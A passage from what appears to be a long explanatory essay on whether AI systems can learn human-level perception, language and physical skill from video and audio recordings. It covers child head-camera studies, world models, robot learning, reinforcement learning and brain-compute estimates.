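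The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four frames from the child's recordings, and it picked the frame whose numbers best matched the word's. It was right 61.6% of the time over 22 words, where guessing would give 25%. When trained with the remarks shuffled among the frames, it scored only 26.7%, so its accuracy depended on the pairing of words with sights. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned in a similar way from 400 million captioned pictures on the web, scored 66.7%.

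The model did much worse with unfamiliar pictures. On photographs of 64 kinds of object against a white background, it scored 34.7%, while CLIP scored 99.4%. Some of its mistakes are easy to understand. For example, people mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so the model came to associate the word with sand.

Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that current models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise usefully. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended the work to all three children, using automatic transcripts that gave about seven times as much data. Frank and colleagues report that the result held up, though accuracy varied among the children.

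This is evidence that simple association can get word learning started, but the result is narrow. The model received transcripts, so it never had to find the words in a stream of sound, and it went through the same recordings many times. It learned little beyond the names of visible things. Vong and colleagues add that the model benefited indirectly from the child's own actions and attention, because the child's head aimed the camera.

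### Forty times as much video

The BabyView recordings are far larger. Frank and colleagues used 2,441 hours from 48 English-hearing children. The earlier study had combined learning to see with learning which words go with which sights. Frank and colleagues separated the two by keeping the vision network fixed and training only the link to words.

The model picked the right photograph out of four 81.6% of the time, over 60 common objects, when it used a vision network that had learned from 1.7 billion web images. It did far worse, at every amount of data, with vision networks trained on the BabyView footage. The gap remained even when the test pictures also came from children's cameras. Yet both kinds of network could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly. The difficulty arose in training, when the model had to link words to objects in a child's blurred and cluttered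 view.

Most of the speech didn't help either. An AI model classified only about 10% of remarks as referring to something visible at the time, though a check against human judgements suggested the true figure was nearer 16%. Accuracy rose to 88.8% when Frank and colleagues trained on the matching 10% alone, and fell sharply when they trained only on the rest.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test with no web data. They trained two kinds of vision-language model from scratch on 863 hours of BabyView, then tested them on nouns, adjectives and simple grammar, where guessing would score 50%.

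| Training data | Model that matches pictures to text | Model that writes captions |
|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' wearable cameras | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned pictures | 66.5% | 61.9% |

All four datasets had roughly the same number of pictures and remarks. Lin and colleagues conclude that the match between words and pictures is what matters. When they deliberately attached captions to the wrong pictures, the matching model's score fell as more captions were wrong, reaching 48.8% when all of them were.

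But the model trained on captioned pictures still scored 61.2% with three-quarters of the captions wrong, well above the BabyView model, so poorly matched speech may not be the whole problem. Some of the difference could arise because a correct caption describes its picture much more fully than a passing remark does. The pictures probably matter too, given what Frank and colleagues found about vision networks trained on the same kind of footage.

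### Physics from a child's point of view

Infants under one react to objects that vanish or pass through walls. Video recorded from a child's viewpoint, full of hands, toys and things falling off tables, might teach a model to do the same better than internet video does. To find out, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, a collection of such video. They tested it on IntPhys2, using its prediction error to measure surprise.

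| Learner | Video | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | The same recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of instructional video | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over a million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| People | | 96% |

Neither the child's footage nor thousands of times as much video made a difference. Su and colleagues suggest that action may be missing, since a child can compare what it does with what it then sees. This is a reasonable guess, but their experiment didn't test it.

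The scores may also understate what the models have learned. Su and colleagues noticed that a model's error rose and fell in nearly the same way for the possible and the impossible clip, so a little noise could determine which clip had the higher average error. V-JEPA 2 did much better on the same test when tested with probes. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that a large V-JEPA model matched people on IntPhys, an older and simpler test.

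In November 2026, *Probing Where Surprise Happens* extended the comparison to BabyView. The new V-JEPA model trained on 2.7 million clips of about two seconds each, or roughly 1,500 hours of video, counting repeated footage. Two of Meta's models trained on over 100 and 150 times as many clips, drawn from large video collections.

After training, the BabyView model was right about 50% of the time on one set of tests and in the mid-50s on IntPhys, where it had started at 50%. One of Meta's models did noticeably better, but its encoder had seven times as many parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of data from that of size. On whether objects move along continuous paths, this model scored about 68% by its error over the whole scene and 73% by its error at the event itself. The SAYCam model scored about 80% over the whole scene but 54% at the event, so much of its apparent success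 had come from errors elsewhere in the picture. All four models scored below 50% on whether a moving object keeps its direction.

A child is awake for 4,000 hours a year, so 1,500 hours is between four and five months. The BabyView model might improve with several years' worth of video. But it improved only slightly over its training, and Meta's models failed some of the same tests despite training on far more video than any child sees.

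### A learner designed for small amounts of data

Aw and colleagues got much better results from 868 hours of the same recordings by changing what the model predicts and how they query it. Their Zero-shot World Model receives one full frame and a tenth of the patches from another, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second mostly show how things have moved.

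After training, the researchers can use those patches as handles. To find the outline of a mug, they

1. give the model a single picture;
2. tell it that one small patch of the mug has shifted slightly to the right;
3. let it predict the rest of the new picture;
4. mark every pixel that moved along with the patch.

The model has learned, without any labelled mugs, that the parts of an object move together, so the marked pixels form the mug. Similarly, the researchers judge depth by comparing views from two cameras, since nearer things shift more between the two views.

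The model judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, and it tracked points and outlined objects nearly as well as systems trained on human labels. It was nearly perfect in most categories of a test on what happens when a hand moves one object that touches or supports another. A version of V-JEPA 2 trained on the same footage did much worse on that test. The results held up when the model was trained on only 132 hours from one child, even in a single pass through the recordings, roughly in order of the child's age.

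This is the best evidence so far that the amount of video in a child's life is enough for basic perception. The learning method also matters a lot, since performance on the same data dropped sharply when Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames. The researchers wrote the questioning procedures by hand and compare them to circuits that evolution might have supplied.

The tests cover only a small part of what a child knows. In the physics test, the researchers gave the model the hand's final position, and a prediction only had to be closer to the real outcome than to the starting frame. The model also has no words. It processes two frames at a time, so it can't keep track of a toy that has gone behind a sofa, and its predictions blur when several outcomes are possible.

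### Children learn faster as they go

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Children start slowly, although people usually treat sample efficiency as a fixed advantage they have over machines. Frank and colleagues point out that one-year-olds have been awake for more hours than the entire BabyView dataset contains, yet recognise few of the object names in the test. The models began to pick up names from much less experience, but children overtake them in the second year.

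Frank measured this acceleration in 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, whose parents repeatedly filled in vocabulary reports. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to t^κ, where t is the child's age. If every hour of listening helped equally, κ would be 1. His estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

Suppose a child has a 20% chance of saying a word at 20 months, or odds of 1 to 4. By 24 months, the child's age, t, has grown by a factor of 1.2. With κ = 1, the odds also grow by a factor of 1.2, and the chance becomes 23%. With κ = 11, the odds grow by a factor of 1.2^11, or about 7.4, and the chance becomes 65%. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can learn "ibex" from one trip to the zoo.

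Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their values of κ clustered around 1, with no sign of acceleration. So training on the wrong kind of text can't be the only reason the models learn slowly.

Part of the children's acceleration may come from growing up, because memory improves and older children recognise words faster. Part may come from learning to learn, as when a child who knows all the other words in a sentence works out the new one. The data don't separate the two. Because they record what children say, some of the change could also reflect a growing ability to speak. Large language models can learn to use a new word from a few examples in a prompt, but usually only after training on far more words than a child hears.

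If children's learning speeds up mainly because of what they have already learned, a machine might do the same with a better training method. If it speeds up because the brain matures on an inherited schedule, engineers would have to build in something equivalent. Either way, Sutskever's complaint that models generalise much worse than people holds more clearly when models are compared with a three-year-old than with a baby.

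### Is the brain a universal learning machine?

How much a machine would need built in depends partly on how much a child inherits. Jacob Cannell argued in a 2015 essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, that children inherit only a learning algorithm, a reward system, a rough layout for the brain and a small library of simple circuits. In his view, we learn everything else, including most of how we see, speak and plan.

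His best evidence comes from brains with unusual inputs. In a study published in 2000, researchers rerouted nerves from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed the edge detectors typical of visual areas, and the ferrets could use it to see, though less well than normal. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in what is normally visual cortex. These regions shouldn't be able to take on new jobs if evolution had wired each of them for only one.

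Cannell also argues that the genome is too small to specify trillions of connections individually, so it must describe large areas of cortex with a simple repeated pattern and leave the details to learning. *AI Learning Efficiency* puts the whole genome at about 700 megabytes, compared with 12 gigabytes for the parameters of a small language model.

The opposing view, evolved modularity, is associated with Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. They see the mind as a collection of specialised programs, each of which evolved for a task such as recognising faces or avoiding predators. A commenter on Cannell's essay made the case for it:

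- The same functions appear in the same places in different people, and even across species.
- Damage to one area can cause a very specific loss, such as the inability to recognise faces, and people often don't recover fully.
- Many newborn mammals can do complicated things almost immediately.
- People learn from much less data than deep learning needs, which suggests that they start with stronger expectations about the world.

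Cannell replied that damaging hardware also destroys the software running on it, so losing a specific ability after brain damage doesn't show that the ability was inborn. Animals with short lives and small brains have less to gain from learning, so they rely more on fixed circuits. He regards the rewiring experiments as decisive, at least for the cortex.

They are strong evidence against a cortex made of fixed, single-purpose parts, but they don't answer the commenter's last point, about data. Evolution could also have contributed a lot even through a small genome. In a universal search, knowing 100 well-chosen bits in advance would cut the work by a factor of about 10^30. The genome's 700 megabytes are too few to store a finished mind, but they can hold far more than 100 bits, which is enough for a very good head start.

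Cannell argues that machines mostly lack the right experience. He writes that data is "all that matters" in the end, and that a universal learner trained in something like a human body would become something like a human mind. His proposal includes the body as well as the data. His favourite example, echolocation, depends on making clicks as well as hearing them, and nobody learns it from recordings of someone else's clicks. If the modular view is closer to the truth, more experience of any kind would be a slow way to make up for missing inborn structure.

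### An inborn teacher

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, keeps much of Cannell's learning machine but gives evolution a larger role. In his account, set out in an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the brain has a *learning subsystem*, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, which starts out knowing almost nothing useful. A *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed at birth and supplies the rewards and other signals that determine what the learner learns. These signals draw human babies to faces and voices, and similar ones may draw young squirrels to acorns.

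What a child will learn isn't known in advance, so a fixed system can't contain a rule about something like embarrassment in front of a teacher. Byrnes suggests that circuits he calls Thought Assessors connect inborn reactions to what the child learns. Each one learns to predict a particular inborn reaction from whatever the learning subsystem is currently representing. For example, a baby laughs when tickled because there is a hint of danger but no real threat. An assessor that learns to predict laughter will gradually link it to peekaboo and then to jokes, and the reaction in turn helps train the learning subsystem.

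A 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman shows how little an inborn signal might need to contain. It starts with a detector for one thing making another move. The mover is usually a hand, so the detector provides labelled examples of hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so a learner that can find hands and faces can work out where someone is looking. A child who can follow a gaze has a good clue to what a speaker is talking about.

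The BabyView models didn't have that clue. If only about a tenth of remarks refer to something in view, a learner that can tell which ones do has a large advantage over one that treats them all alike. Frank and colleagues mention evidence that toddlers who are more sensitive to social cues tend to learn words faster. Lin and colleagues list gaze, pointing and shared attention among the things current models lack, along with action and a longer memory for what people were just talking about.

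Some biological evidence supports Byrnes's division. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where he would expect to find evolution's detailed instructions. But he hasn't fully worked out the circuits behind specific social instincts, and according to the *Asterisk* essay, testing them would probably take large brain-mapping projects and years of work.

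If Byrnes is right, a learner trained only to predict video and audio lacks a set of training signals that babies have. Next-frame prediction weights every pixel equally, whereas a baby's brain treats a face as more important than a wall. Engineers could in principle add such signals for a learner that trains on recordings, by making it predict gaze direction or by giving extra weight to speech about visible things. But rewards for exploring or for getting an answer from a parent only work for a learner that can act.

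### Competence without sight or hearing

Deafblind people provide another test of what experience is necessary. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language from a teacher who spelled words into her hand, and earned a university degree. Some people argue from such cases that intelligence doesn't need rich video and audio, and that text is enough because it contains the relations between ideas that matter for thought.

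The first part of the argument is sound. Finger-spelling at 60 words a minute delivers about six bytes a second, while LeCun's estimate for the eyes is 1.7 million. A person can reach full adult competence in language and reasoning without most of those visual bytes. This seriously weakens the argument that text can't be enough because it contains too few bytes.

The second part doesn't follow. A deafblind child still has touch, smell, balance and a sense of where each limb is, and can learn about shape, weight, and cause and effect by handling things. Helen Keller could also see and hear for her first 19 months. Deafblind children get a great deal of individual help from skilled teachers, and they have human brains. Almost none of our ancestors were deafblind, so evolution had little chance to adapt humans to deafblindness, and the children's success probably comes from general abilities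 that don't depend on the usual senses. But humans can inherit general abilities too, and a language model doesn't inherit them.

The argument shows that rich sight and sound aren't necessary, but premise 3 is that they are sufficient. A deafblind child learns without most of the sights and sounds that a video model gets, relying instead on touch, action, teaching and an evolved brain. A model trained only on recordings has very little of these.

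## From watching to acting

A learner trained on recordings sees what people did and what happened next, but not what would have happened if they had done something else, which it needs to know in order to act. Physical skill is therefore the hardest test of Premise 3, because a machine has to predict the results of its own movements.

### One set of videos, two explanations

Suppose a silent security camera films a worker beside a gate. In half the clips, the worker pulls a lever and the gate opens a second later. In the other half, the worker doesn't touch the lever and the gate stays shut.

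The lever may open the gate, or a hidden timer may open it in half the clips, just after a buzzer sounds. In that case, the worker pulls the lever on hearing the buzzer, and the lever only resets a counter.

Both explanations give a probability of ½ to "pull, then open" and ½ to "no pull, then shut". A model that predicts the video has the same loss under either one, 1 bit per clip for whether the worker pulls and 0 bits for what the gate does, so even a million more clips wouldn't distinguish them. Even Solomonoff induction would leave the ratio of their starting weights unchanged. Its guarantee would still hold, because it covers predictions of the footage.

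No amount of this footage can show whether the lever or the timer opens the gate, but a robot could find out by taking the worker's place and pulling the lever a few times at random. If the lever opens the gate, it will open after every pull. If the timer opens it, it will open after about half the pulls. One failure would rule out the lever, while five successes in a row would have only a 1 in 32 chance of happening if the timer were responsible.

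Recordings also leave out the commands behind each movement. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, separates what an agent does from what its actions cause. Video without action labels gives only the combination:

P(next frame) = sum over all actions of P(action) × P(next frame | action)

Suppose a game character jumps in 30% of similar moments. A recording of the screen doesn't show whether players pressed the jump key 30% of the time and always got a jump, or pressed it 60% of the time and got a jump from half of those presses.

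### When recordings are enough

Passive data can settle the gate question if the footage shows more. Suppose the camera also shows a warning light, which is on in 100 clips and off in another 100. The worker usually responds to the light, pulling the lever in 90 of the lit clips and 10 of the dark ones. If the timer controls the gate, the gate opens in every lit clip and no dark one. If the lever controls it, the gate opens whenever the worker pulls. These predictions differ in the ten lit clips without a pull and the ten dark clips with one, so those clips show which explanation is correct.

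The learner has to take the light into account. If the timer is responsible, the gate still opens in 90% of the clips with a pull, which makes the lever look effective. Comparing lit clips only with other lit clips, and dark clips only with other dark clips, shows that pulling makes no difference. The average opening rate across the two kinds is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0% = 50%, the rate a robot pulling at random would find.

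So recordings are enough when they show everything that influenced both the person's choice and the outcome, and when people sometimes made each choice in each situation. Sound can help, since an audible buzzer would give the learner the same information as the light. If a worker explained the timer on camera, that would immediately resolve the ambiguity for a learner that understood speech.

Real footage often lacks the variety of actions a learner needs. A toddler pushes and drops things almost at random, but a video of a professional cook rarely shows what happens when the sauce burns. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *DreamDojo* that most robot datasets consist of expert demonstrations, and that models trained on them often fail to respond properly to unusual actions.

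### Working out which keys a player pressed

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI found a way to recover missing actions from videos of the game Minecraft. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, describe the method:

1. Paid players recorded their games along with every key press and mouse movement. The best version used 1,962 hours of these recordings.
2. A network learned to work out the player's action at each moment from the frames before and after it. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly in new recordings.
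3. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video.
4. A second network learned to predict a player's next action from the earlier frames alone, and so to imitate the players.

The second step is much easier than the fourth. If a character leaves the ground in the next frame, the player must have pressed the jump key, but predicting the jump requires guessing what the player wants. The labelling network needed only about a hundredth as much data as a network trained to imitate.

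The imitator learned to chop down trees, hunt animals and swim. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After reinforcement learning, it could make diamond tools, which takes a skilled person over 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions.

This method requires the players and the model to have the same controls. A robot learning from a video of a person folding a towel doesn't share the person's controls, because its motors don't correspond to human muscles.

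### Action codes without labels

DreamDojo avoids the problem by learning its own description of actions. It is a world model, which here means a model that predicts how a scene will change in response to an action. Gao and colleagues trained it on 44,711 hours of first-person video recorded at home and at work.

One network takes two consecutive frames and produces a code of 32 numbers. Another takes the first frame and the code and reconstructs the second frame. Since 32 numbers can't hold a whole picture, the first network learns to use them for whatever changed, which is mostly the person's movement. Similar movements get similar codes even in different places. The world model learns to predict video from these codes, and later training on a robot's recordings replaces the codes with the robot's commands.

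The codes don't fully solve the causal problem. In the gate videos, the code could record the gate's opening along with the pull, as if both were part of the worker's action.

The codes do make video more useful, though. Gao and colleagues measured how closely predicted robot videos matched real ones, using a score in decibels where higher is better. On one test, a model with no training on human video scored 19.95. Learning to predict human video without codes made almost no difference (19.92), while learning with codes raised the score to 20.34. Using hand positions measured by a headset raised it to 20.47, so the codes recovered most of the benefit of real action labels. On a second test, prediction without codes did help, giving more than half the improvement that measured actions gave. All the models started from a video generator already trained on other video, so these figures show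 only the effect of additional training.

More human video brought small gains. On a test designed to resemble the largest dataset, 55 hours of laboratory recordings improved the score by 0.35 decibels, and adding the other 44,656 hours improved it by only another 0.10. Every version trained for the same number of steps, so this experiment measures the benefit of more varied video, not of longer training.

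### Sixty-two hours with a robot arm

A third approach is to learn mostly from ordinary video and then add a little robot data. After V-JEPA 2's encoder had been trained on internet video, Assran and colleagues froze it and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters. They trained the predictor on under 62 hours of video of one type of robot arm, along with the position of its gripper in each frame. The recordings included failed attempts and had no scores.

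The predictor takes a summary of the current scene and a proposed movement, and predicts the next summary. The robot gets a picture of the goal and chooses the movement whose predicted summary is closest to the picture's summary. If the goal's summary were (2, 5) and two movements led to (2, 4) and (0, 5), the differences would add up to 1 and 2, so the robot would choose the first. In practice, the system tries 800 sampled movements in each of ten rounds, concentrating on the most promising ones. The robot makes the chosen movement, looks again and plans the next.

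The table compares this system with Octo, an earlier robot model trained to imitate recorded actions. Each figure is the average success rate from ten trials in each of two laboratories absent from the training data.

| Task | V-JEPA 2's robot version | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
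| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but the system needed a lot of help. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final one. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan. Longer plans are harder because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

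A successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of using more robot data and compute. It trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of robot video. Prediction error followed a scaling law, and a curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters accurately forecast the error of the larger ones. In simulation, the ability to reach a position appeared at about 10^20 FLOP of training, the ability to get round an obstacle at about 10^21, and the ability to push an object towards a target at about 10^22.

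On a real arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials and lifted them in 50%, but completed only 27% of pick-and-place trials. It received only a picture of the final state as its goal, so its pick-and-place result isn't directly comparable with V-JEPA 2's. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a robot model that follows written instructions, succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials but only 5% of grasping trials and 0% of lifting trials.

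Zholus and colleagues estimate that their models are close to the lowest error possible with this training method and data, so enlarging them would probably help little. But training them to predict ten steps ahead instead of two lowered that limit, so some of the apparent limit came from the training method, as it did with Apple's speech model.

### Whether more human video keeps helping

The best evidence that it does comes from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZimaBlue*. They started with a video generator and trained it further on mostly first-person video, with written instructions where available. They then added 6,000 hours of data from several kinds of robot, including the robots' actions, and finished with about 300 hours from the robot they would test. None of the 12 test tasks appeared in the training data. Four took place under flashing lights or with unfamiliar tablecloths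 and distracting objects.

| Training before the final stage | Eight standard tasks | Four altered tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original video generator | 46.7% | 15.0% | 36.1% |
| 6,000 hours of robot data | 57.9% | 22.5% | 46.1% |
| The same, plus 60,000 hours of human video | 82.9% | 35.0% | 66.9% |
| The same, plus 120,000 hours of human video | 87.9% | 57.5% | 77.8% |

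Doubling the video from 60,000 to 120,000 hours added 5 points on the standard tasks and 22.5 on the altered ones. The second gain is encouraging but uncertain, because it comes from only 40 trials, in which successes rose from 14 to 23. The extra video seems to have helped the robot more with unfamiliar surroundings than with basic movements. The robot still sometimes lost contact with an object or failed to move on after completing a step correctly.

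Performance was much worse on longer tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. In a simulated kitchen, *ZimaBlue* reports success on 16.5% of such tasks, about twice the best previous result for a model of its type. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which learned from 100,000 hours of real robot data, succeeded on 32.1%. The two systems differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that an hour of robot experience still teaches a robot considerably more than an hour of watching people.

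In *V-JEPA Policy*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the value of watching in a more controlled way, although with videos of robots instead of people. They trained a predictor on robot videos with written instructions but no actions, then trained it together with a new network that produces actions. On a simulated test with altered conditions, this raised success from 79.25% to 91.50%. Training much longer on the task itself, without the extra videos, reached only 81.64%. On two real tasks with a two-armed robot, successes rose from 18 to 32 in 40 trials (45% to 80%).

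Some of this benefit probably came from language. In simulation, success improved most on reworded instructions, rising from 64.9% to 94.6%. But the robot also performed better with new starting positions and surface textures, which is harder to attribute to the written instructions.

Precise hand movements may need more than video. *Scaling Dexterous Manipulation via Action Representation Pretraining* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people's hand and finger-joint positions, captured by sensors or tracking. Its model learned a compact description of these movements before learning to control a robot. It succeeded in 44.7% of simulated two-handed tasks, compared with 10.1% for another model, π0.5. When the researchers added data, covering a wider range of tasks mattered most, which matches the need for varied actions in the gate example.

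### What reinforcement learning adds

Prediction and imitation teach a model what people usually do. Reinforcement learning trains it on the results of its own actions, and those results can distinguish between causal explanations that fit the same recordings. As with AIXI, the learner's choices affect what it sees, so it can look for information that the recordings lack.

Acting also lets the learner practise recovering from its own mistakes. An imitator with a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable error at each step will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Skilled people rarely make the same errors, so recordings of them seldom show how to recover. A learner that acts for itself makes these errors repeatedly and can find out how to recover from them.

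Rewards also focus training on what matters for the task. If a robot is rewarded for keeping a box on a table, training strongly favors getting the few crucial pixels right, even though they barely affect a video model's loss. Because the reward doesn't depend on copying anyone, the learner may also find a method that no recording shows.

These advantages make reinforcement learning a strong candidate for supplying what a video learner lacks. Its serious weakness is that the learner can't learn from rewards until it gets some. In VPT's version of Minecraft, an agent must hold down the attack button for 60 steps in a row to collect one log. If it presses or releases the button at random at each step, its chance of doing this is 1 in 2^60, or about 1 in 10^18.

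### Experience first or prediction first

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton argued in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that AI should learn mainly from its own experience. Human data is limited, and imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know. An agent's experience grows and becomes more useful as the agent improves. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years from one continuous stream of actions and observations. Rewards should come from measured results, such as a heart rate or an exam score, because human judges may reject a good idea they don't understand.

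One of their examples is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated around 100 million more by trial and error, with a computer checking each one. This supports their case for experience, but it also shows why many researchers prefer to begin with prediction, since the human proofs gave the system a starting point from which some of its attempts would succeed.

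Pretraining on video before reinforcement learning makes the first reward easier to reach. A model that already succeeds once in 100 attempts needs about 100 attempts to earn its first reward, while a random agent in VPT's Minecraft environment would need about 10^18 attempts to get a log. Baker and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach their pretrained model tasks that it could not teach a model starting from scratch.

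Human recordings aren't always necessary, though. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data, using simpler controls than VPT. All the agents found diamonds within 100 million steps. But DreamerV3 also relied heavily on prediction. Most of what it learned about the game came from training a world model on its own experience to reconstruct what it saw. So the useful comparison is between learning to predict from other people's recordings and learning to predict from the agent's own actions.

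Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned only from recordings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how Dreamer 4 trained a world model on 2,541 hours of human play, then practised inside that model without playing the real game. It was the first agent to collect diamonds from recordings alone, and it used a hundredth of VPT's data. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), since updated, compares this to how developers train language models, first by prediction and then by reinforcement learning. But Dreamer 4's recordings included every key press and mouse movement, and ordinary video lacks such action labels.

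The difficulty for robots is the time and expense of getting experience. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning already works very well where attempts are quick and inexpensive, as in games and mathematics, and that the main obstacle elsewhere is the time and expense of acting to get a reward. If one attempt takes a minute, a single robot needs 69 days for 100,000 attempts. Delays are also a problem because the learner may have changed a great deal by the time a result arrives. The usual correction weights each result by how much more likely the learner is to take that action now than when it acted. If a rare action becomes 5% more likely with each update, its weight after 100 updates is 1.05^100, or about 131, so a few results can outweigh all the others.

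Yang proposes that agents practise mostly in a world model and use occasional real trials to correct both the agent and the model. The real trials are essential because a world model trained only on the gate footage could teach a robot to pull the lever even if the timer opened the gate. In a fruit-packing task, DreamDojo's simulated success rates closely tracked the real ones across different versions of a robot's controller, with a correlation of 0.995. But the simulated rates were often too high, and the model was poor at simulating unusual actions such as slapping.

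### Learning during use

Most AI models stop learning when their training ends, but they can still adapt to their current input and plan. Gao and colleagues had DreamDojo, a world model, predict the results of several actions proposed by different versions of a controller, and the robot carried out the most promising one. This nearly doubled its success rate compared with choosing at random. But neither the controller nor the world model learned from the outcome, so the robot could repeat the same mistake.

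Robots can learn from repeated rounds of practice. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported training a robot model on its own attempts and on corrections from people who took control when it went wrong. The tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The model had already learned from demonstrations and text, so this is evidence that experience helps when added to predictive training, but not that it can replace that training.

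This is far from how a child learns. The robot practised chosen tasks, and people supplied many of the corrections and judged the results. A learner that improved continuously in an ordinary home would have to recognise its own successes, explore without breaking things, and keep its old skills while learning new ones. Keeping old skills is already a problem when developers adapt a model to a new robot. Gao and colleagues say that researchers have not yet studied in depth how to preserve what a world model learned from human video during this adaptation.

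## Compute, data supply and cost

A learner trained on video and audio can use the enormous number of recordings that already exist, whereas robots need costly practice. Premise 4 is that enough computing power to learn from these recordings exists or can be bought. People usually test this by estimating how much computing a brain does in a lifetime and comparing it with the computing used in a training run.

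### The brain in operations per second

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four kinds of estimate:

- **Mechanism:** Count the signals that pass between neurons and the arithmetic needed to imitate each one. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, this comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.
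- **Function:** Take a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain.
- **Physical limit:** Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature pays for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.
- **Communication:** Work back from how fast information moves around the brain. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly.

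Carlsmith trusts the first method most. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required below 10%. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that showing an amount is enough is easier than showing it is necessary.

His estimates also assume the right software and plenty of memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the connections in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate them at every step.

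### A thousand lifetimes in one training run

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP by age 30. Carlsmith's plausible range gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP to train, according to Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), an Italian version of a New York Times article. Companies don't publish such numbers, and Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) traces this one to estimates by Epoch AI. If the figure is right, one training run used about as much computation as 1,000 people's brains do by the age of 30, or ten people's if the brain's computation is at the top of the plausible range. The run would fall short of one person's total only if a brain needs far more computation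 than Carlsmith thinks likely. For example, at 10^21 FLOP per second, the lifetime total would be 10^30 FLOP.

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the GPT-6 Astra training run the company's first on more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives its length as 90 to 120 days. Each GPU must therefore have averaged about 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP per second, which is close to Carlsmith's figure for a brain.

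Infobae estimates the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, assuming $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. That looks low for 2026. Nvidia's B200, a chip of the same generation, rented for $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). At those rates, the run would have cost $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. Large customers often pay less than the market rate, but prices have been rising. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for a B200 to $8.50 in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

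At $5.65 an hour and the speed of the Astra run, a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, the rate used for all compute costs below. Buying as much computation as a brain does by age 30 would cost about $1.4 million, which many universities could afford.

### When the learner needs more experience than a person

Computation alone has not been enough to match human competence. Training GPT-4 (2023) took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 20 human lifetimes of brain computation, yet the model couldn't do everything a typical adult can do, even at a keyboard.

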